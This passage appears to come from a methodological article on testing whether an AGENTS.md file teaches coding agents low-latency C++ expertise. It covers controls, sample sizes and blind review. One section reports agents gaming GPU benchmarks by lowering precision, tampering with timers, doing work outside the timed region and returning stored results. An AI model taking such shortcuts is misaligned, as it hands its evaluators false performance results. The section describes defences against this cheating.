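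If this explanation is right, agents should need little help with well-known low-latency techniques, such as reusing memory, pinning threads and separating counters, and more with a firm's own hardware, its unusual libraries and the undocumented behaviour of an exchange. That fits Optiver's experience, but neither account includes a comparison of an agent with and without the written information.

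The simulator also makes the work easier than it would be on a trading server. It gives the agent an exact cycle count after each change, so even a small improvement is visible. On a real server, the agent may need hundreds of thousands of messages to tell whether a change reduced the rare delays, and the result may differ on another processor or at the end of a busy day.

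## How to test whether a file has transferred expertise

Developers of low-latency software could run the missing experiment themselves. Suppose the team behind the message-passing program has written a two-page AGENTS.md and claims that it teaches agents low-latency C++. The file has build commands, a map of the folders and five rules on topics like memory allocation and queue layout.

The team first needs a standard that an attempt can fail. For example, a specialist might decide that an attempt passes if the program gives correct results in every hidden test and at most 0.01% of messages take longer than 10 microseconds. The team should write down this standard, the main comparison and the smallest gain worth having before the first run, because otherwise it could pick whichever measure happened to improve.

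### Five conditions

The agent attempts every task under five conditions, with the same model, harness, tools and time limit:

| Condition | What the agent receives besides the task and the repository |
|---|---|
| No file | Nothing |
| Full file | The AGENTS.md as written |
| Irrelevant file | A text of the same length and style on another subject, such as accessible web pages |
| Stripped file | The AGENTS.md with neutral text in place of the five key rules |
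| Example code | A fast queue and buffer pool by the same expert, without comments |

Comparing the full file with no file shows whether the file is worth having, but not why. The agent might do better because the build commands save time, or because any page of instructions makes it work more carefully. Comparing the full file with the irrelevant one controls for the second explanation. Comparing the irrelevant file with no file measures the effect of extra text alone, which could be negative.

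The main comparison is between the full file and the stripped one, because they differ only in the rules that are supposed to contain the expertise. Comparing the agent's results with the example code and with no file shows what it learns from code alone. If the agent does as well with the example code as with the full file, the team could point agents to good code instead of writing rules.

These controls can change the conclusion. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a skill that tells a model to treat its program as a scientific hypothesis and try to refute it. A very small model had eight attempts at each of 164 problems. It solved 34.8% of them without the skill and 56.7% with it. But it also solved 56.7% with only the skill's headings, and 54.3% with general advice of the same length. Without those last two conditions, the procedure would have seemed to add about 22 percentage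 points.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, compared written rules with code examples as ways to guide agents. They asked agents to extend a web program in which all the existing code used one of two acceptable designs, and wanted the new code to use the other. Agents wrote working code with the intended design in 59 of 60 attempts with a written rule, 38 of 60 with a code example and none without guidance. Because the two designs were equally good, the experiment measured whether agents followed the guidance, not whether they gained expertise from it.

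The same study found that agents copy nearby code, and that moving an example to a different file could raise the number of agents that followed it from none to all. The team should therefore put the example code in the same place every time. They also need some tasks in parts of the program with no good queue nearby, because where there is one, an agent without the instruction file could copy it.

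The team should check the logs to confirm that the file's text reached the model. In *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't*, a developer describes a run in which the agent read only the first 60 lines of a 142-line AGENTS.md, although the section most relevant to the task came later.

### Tasks where the rules help, harm or need adapting

A rule from the file applies to each task in the first group. For example, two busy threads on different cores might share a queue whose counters are on the same cache line. In the task description, the tester asks for shorter delays without mentioning cache lines.

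In the second group, a rule seems to apply but would do harm. Suppose the program keeps two 8-byte counters for each of a million clients, and a single thread updates them all. No other core competes for these counters, so separating them brings no benefit. If an agent gives each counter its own 128 bytes, the table grows from 16 MB to 256 MB, which is too large for most processors' caches, so looking up a client becomes slower.

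The team should report the two groups separately. If the file raises the score by 20 points in the first group and lowers it by 20 in the second, the average change is zero when the groups are the same size, even though the file has a large effect. This pattern would mean that the agent had learned the technique but not when to use it.

The third group uses unfamiliar hardware. The file recommends a distance of 128 bytes because of the firm's own servers. IBM's mainframe processors have 256-byte cache lines, so two counters 128 bytes apart can still share one. An agent that understood the reason for the rule would look up the line size or measure it, while one that had learned only the number would write 128. Yang and colleagues similarly chose the little-known language FlyDSL for their GPU benchmark to test learning rather than recall.

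A specialist who has not read the file should write the tasks, and the file's author should not see them. Otherwise the tasks could match the file more closely than real work would.

### Screening tasks for each agent

All 52 runs in the developer's experiment gave the right answer, with or without the file, so the experiment could not have shown any effect on correctness. İşcan had the same limitation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 95.1% of the problems without the skill.

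The team should therefore try each candidate task several times without the file. In the first and third groups, it can discard tasks that the agent always passes. Tasks the agent always fails need more care, because the file may supply the knowledge the agent lacks. In SkillsBench, for instance, agents nearly always failed the flood-risk task until they had the skill. For these tasks, the team can give the agent a direct hint from the specialist and discard the task if the agent still fails.

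For tasks where a rule would do harm, the team instead needs ones that the agent usually passes without the file. If the agent already fails most of them, its results have little room to get worse.

Each agent needs its own task screening, since a task that is borderline for one may be trivial for another. A measure of difficulty that works for one agent may also fail for another. The screening software in Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* measured effort by the number of turns. Codex recorded one turn per session however much work it did, so the software wrongly dropped eight demanding tasks as trivial.

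The screening runs should not count as results, so the comparison needs fresh runs in every condition. If the team keeps tasks because the agent failed each one three times, some of those failures will have been bad luck, and the agent will tend to do better next time even without the file.

### Hidden tests, repeated runs and timing

The agent needs a benchmark to work with, but the tests that decide whether it passes should stay hidden until it has finished. These tests should use different message patterns from the benchmark and accept any design that meets the standard. Khatri also removed each repository's later history and blocked access to GitHub, where the agent could have found the real solution.

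Testing a file takes more than one run per task, because results vary even when nothing in the set-up changes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of 500 bug-fixing tasks. Across ten repeats of the whole benchmark with an identical set-up, the highest and lowest pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero did not remove the variation. One agent passed 34.4% of attempts on average but solved only 15.5% of tasks in all five of its attempts.

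Costs and times can vary even more. In one comparison, the agent read 42% less new text with the developer's file, but the file may not have caused the drop. Across ten runs without it, the amount ranged from 2,554 to 15,417 tokens, and the average with the file was well inside this range. Much of the variation depended on whether the agent opened one large source file in full. The first run of each batch also cost more than the rest, so the team should run the conditions in a random order instead of finishing one before starting the next.

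To measure speed, the team runs the finished programs on one dedicated machine, with the processor's clock speed fixed and the threads pinned to the same cores. It alternates between programs from different conditions so that temperature changes affect both conditions. It then calculates a paired ratio for each task, as in MetaKernelBench but with 99.9th-percentile latency instead of running time, and takes the geometric mean of these ratios.

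An incorrect program has no meaningful ratio, however fast it runs. Leaving out incorrect programs can distort the comparison, because the file may help the agent solve harder tasks on which its programs are slower. The pass rate should therefore be the main result, with ratios reported for the tasks the agent solved in both conditions.

### How many tasks?

The simplest calculation assumes that every attempt is at a different task. To compare pass rates p₁ and p₂, each condition needs

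n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

attempts. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call its power. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the team needs

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1² ≈ 385

attempts in each condition.

In practice, the agent attempts the same tasks in both conditions, and several times each. Using the same tasks helps because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. But five attempts at one task are worth less than one attempt at each of five tasks, because the file may help with some tasks and not others. A formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) covers both points:

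N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

N is the number of tasks, K the number of attempts per task in each condition, and δ the difference to detect. σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much results vary between attempts at the same task, and ω² measures how much the file's true effect varies between tasks. The team can estimate them from a small trial. Suppose that σ₁² and σ₂² are both 0.15 and the effect has a standard deviation of 25 points, which makes ω² 0.0625. For a 10-point effect, the formula gives:

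| Attempts per task in each condition | Tasks | Total attempts in two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 570 |
| 3 | 128 | 768 |
| 5 | 97 | 970 |
| 10 | 73 | 1,460 |

Repeating each task reduces the number of tasks a specialist has to write, but each extra repeat helps less. Even with unlimited repeats, the team would need about 50 tasks.

Khatri used a simulation instead and estimated that 80% power for a 10-point effect requires about 120 to 200 tasks. The result for three attempts is near the lower end of this range. If the effect varied by 35 points between tasks instead of 25, that result would rise to 175 tasks. Khatri concludes that repeats barely help, but the simulation doesn't really support this. With 17 tasks, going from three attempts to ten greatly improved the power to detect a 15-point effect, from 13% to 58%, though 58% is still too low for a reliable experiment.

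Each group of tasks needs its own sample size calculation. The team could use 128 tasks where a rule applies, and 32 in each of the other two groups if it only wants to detect effects of 20 points there. With three attempts per task in each of five conditions, the test would require 2,880 attempts, or $14,400 if each costs $5. Testing several comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. Dividing the 5% risk equally among four comparisons would raise the 128 tasks to 182.

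A small team could limit the comparison to the full and stripped files on 32 tasks, which takes 192 attempts. The team would have a good chance of detecting a 20-point effect but would probably miss a 10-point effect.

### Is the effect too small to matter?

Suppose the full file scores 3 points higher than the stripped one on the 128 tasks. With the variation assumed above, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about -4 to +10 points. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a gain of almost 10 points, so the team can't conclude that the rules have no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result is not evidence that there is no difference.

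Equivalence testing checks whether an effect is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest in advance. If the team decides that anything under 5 points is unimportant, it runs one test to rule out an effect of -5 points or lower and another to rule out +5 or higher. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between -5 and +5, and the team can then call the effect negligible. In the example, the interval runs from about -3 to +9, so the result is inconclusive.

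Showing that an effect is small takes more tasks than detecting a large one. If the true effect is zero and the agent attempts each task three times per condition, 80% power requires

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.1625 / 0.05² ≈ 557

tasks, where 0.1625 is the same variation as before (0.0625 + 0.15/3 + 0.15/3). The number is 1.28 instead of 0.84 because both tests have to succeed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 0.84 in a similar formula, which gives a power of only 60% and makes the required samples too small.

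The choice of tasks can also make a file look harmless, because almost any file would appear to have no effect if enough of the tasks were too easy or too hard. Most of Khatri's tasks had this problem. Khatri reports that the data rule out differences of more than 10 points for Claude and 15 for Codex, but does not present this as a properly powered test.

An average change near zero can also hide many changes in both directions. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on office tasks. Across 18 comparisons, adding skills was followed by a change from fail to pass 553 times and from pass to fail 324 times. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these changes were due to chance. The team can estimate how many changes in its own test are due to chance by comparing two sets of runs without the file.

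### Leaked solutions and familiar tasks

The file or the example code may contain part of a solution. The team should finish the file before the specialist writes the tasks, then search it for code and numbers that also appear in the reference solutions. The file can keep a general rule that happens to solve a task, but not a tile size or buffer size that fits only that task.

Models may also have seen a task in training, especially if it comes from a public repository. This raises the results in every condition and leaves less room for the file to improve them, so the experiment may underestimate the file's value. New tasks on private code are safest. If the team uses public code, it should rename the components and block web searches so that the agent can't find the original.

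### Programs that cheat the timer

Agents sometimes find ways to improve a measured time without making the program faster. In NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 GPU problems, evaluators rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common shortcut, found in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precision than the task required. Another 134 kernels tampered with the timing functions, 100 did some of the work where the timer didn't record it, and 67 stored a correct result and returned it during the timed runs.

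The evaluators responded by checking the timing functions for changes, giving each run new inputs, and clearing the GPU's cache. They also had a language model inspect the code before each run. People reviewed any solution that might become a new baseline, because agents kept finding new shortcuts.

For the message-passing program, the simplest defence is to keep the timer where the agent can't tamper with it. *CANN Bench* (2026) lists this among its principles, and *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts the timer in a separate process. The team could use a second computer to send messages, record when the replies arrive and check every reply. The team should also vary the contents of the messages so that the program can't reuse old answers.

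The team should count any program that cheats as a failure and report how many did so in each condition, because a file that heavily emphasizes speed could make agents more likely to take shortcuts.

### Model judges and blind review

Tests don't measure some qualities of code, such as whether another engineer could safely change it. A language model can judge thousands of programs cheaply, but it may give high scores for the wrong reasons. İşcan found that a model judge gave very consistent scores, yet awarded 10 of 20 points for substance to a text that contained only the skill's headings. In a study that İşcan cites, cosmetic changes to code shifted judges' verdicts by up to 26.7 percentage points. An agent that has read the file might write comments about "hot paths" and "false sharing", and a judge could score its code higher for the vocabulary alone.

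A judge is still useful for finding suspicious programs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had two models from different companies separately inspect 453 kernels that had passed stricter tests and still seemed fast. The message-passing team could do the same and have a person check every program that either model flags.

To assess the qualities themselves, the team should ask low-latency specialists who did not write the file to compare programs. Each specialist sees two correct programs for the same task, one written with the full file and one with the stripped file, in random order and without comments. The specialist chooses which one to accept into the project and explains why. The explanations may reveal problems that the tests missed, such as a queue that loses messages when the program shuts down.

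With 40 pairs from different tasks, specialists would have to prefer the program written with the full file in at least 27 for a statistically significant result. Two specialists should judge each pair independently, because a preference they don't share may be a matter of taste. The team can also include a few programs with a known, subtle fault to see whether the specialists notice it.

The review may not be completely blind, since a specialist might recognise a design that the file recommends. The team can ask reviewers to guess which program came from the full file. If they are right much more than half the time, their preferences deserve less weight.

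### Retesting with new models

A result applies only to the models in the experiment. Suppose an agent's pass rate is 40% with the stripped file and 60% with the full one. A year later, a new model reaches 62% and 63%. The pass rate with the full file has risen, but the transfer from its rules has fallen from 20 points to 1. The team would miss this if it ran the new model only with the full file.

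A model can also become unavailable during an experiment. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) switched to GPT-5.4 for the last part of its study after losing access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and did not directly compare scores from the two models. Mixing runs from the different conditions from the start limits the damage, because the runs completed before the loss still form a fair comparison.

For each new model, the team should screen the tasks again and replace those that have become too easy. It should keep the tasks private and write some new ones, since the old ones may have leaked. The tasks where following a rule would do harm remain important even if the model no longer needs the file. A model that already separates counters when appropriate might still follow an unneeded rule and separate them where it shouldn't.

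The team can also remove one rule at a time to see which ones still help. It could then delete general rules that a new model follows without being told and keep local facts, such as which queues are idle.
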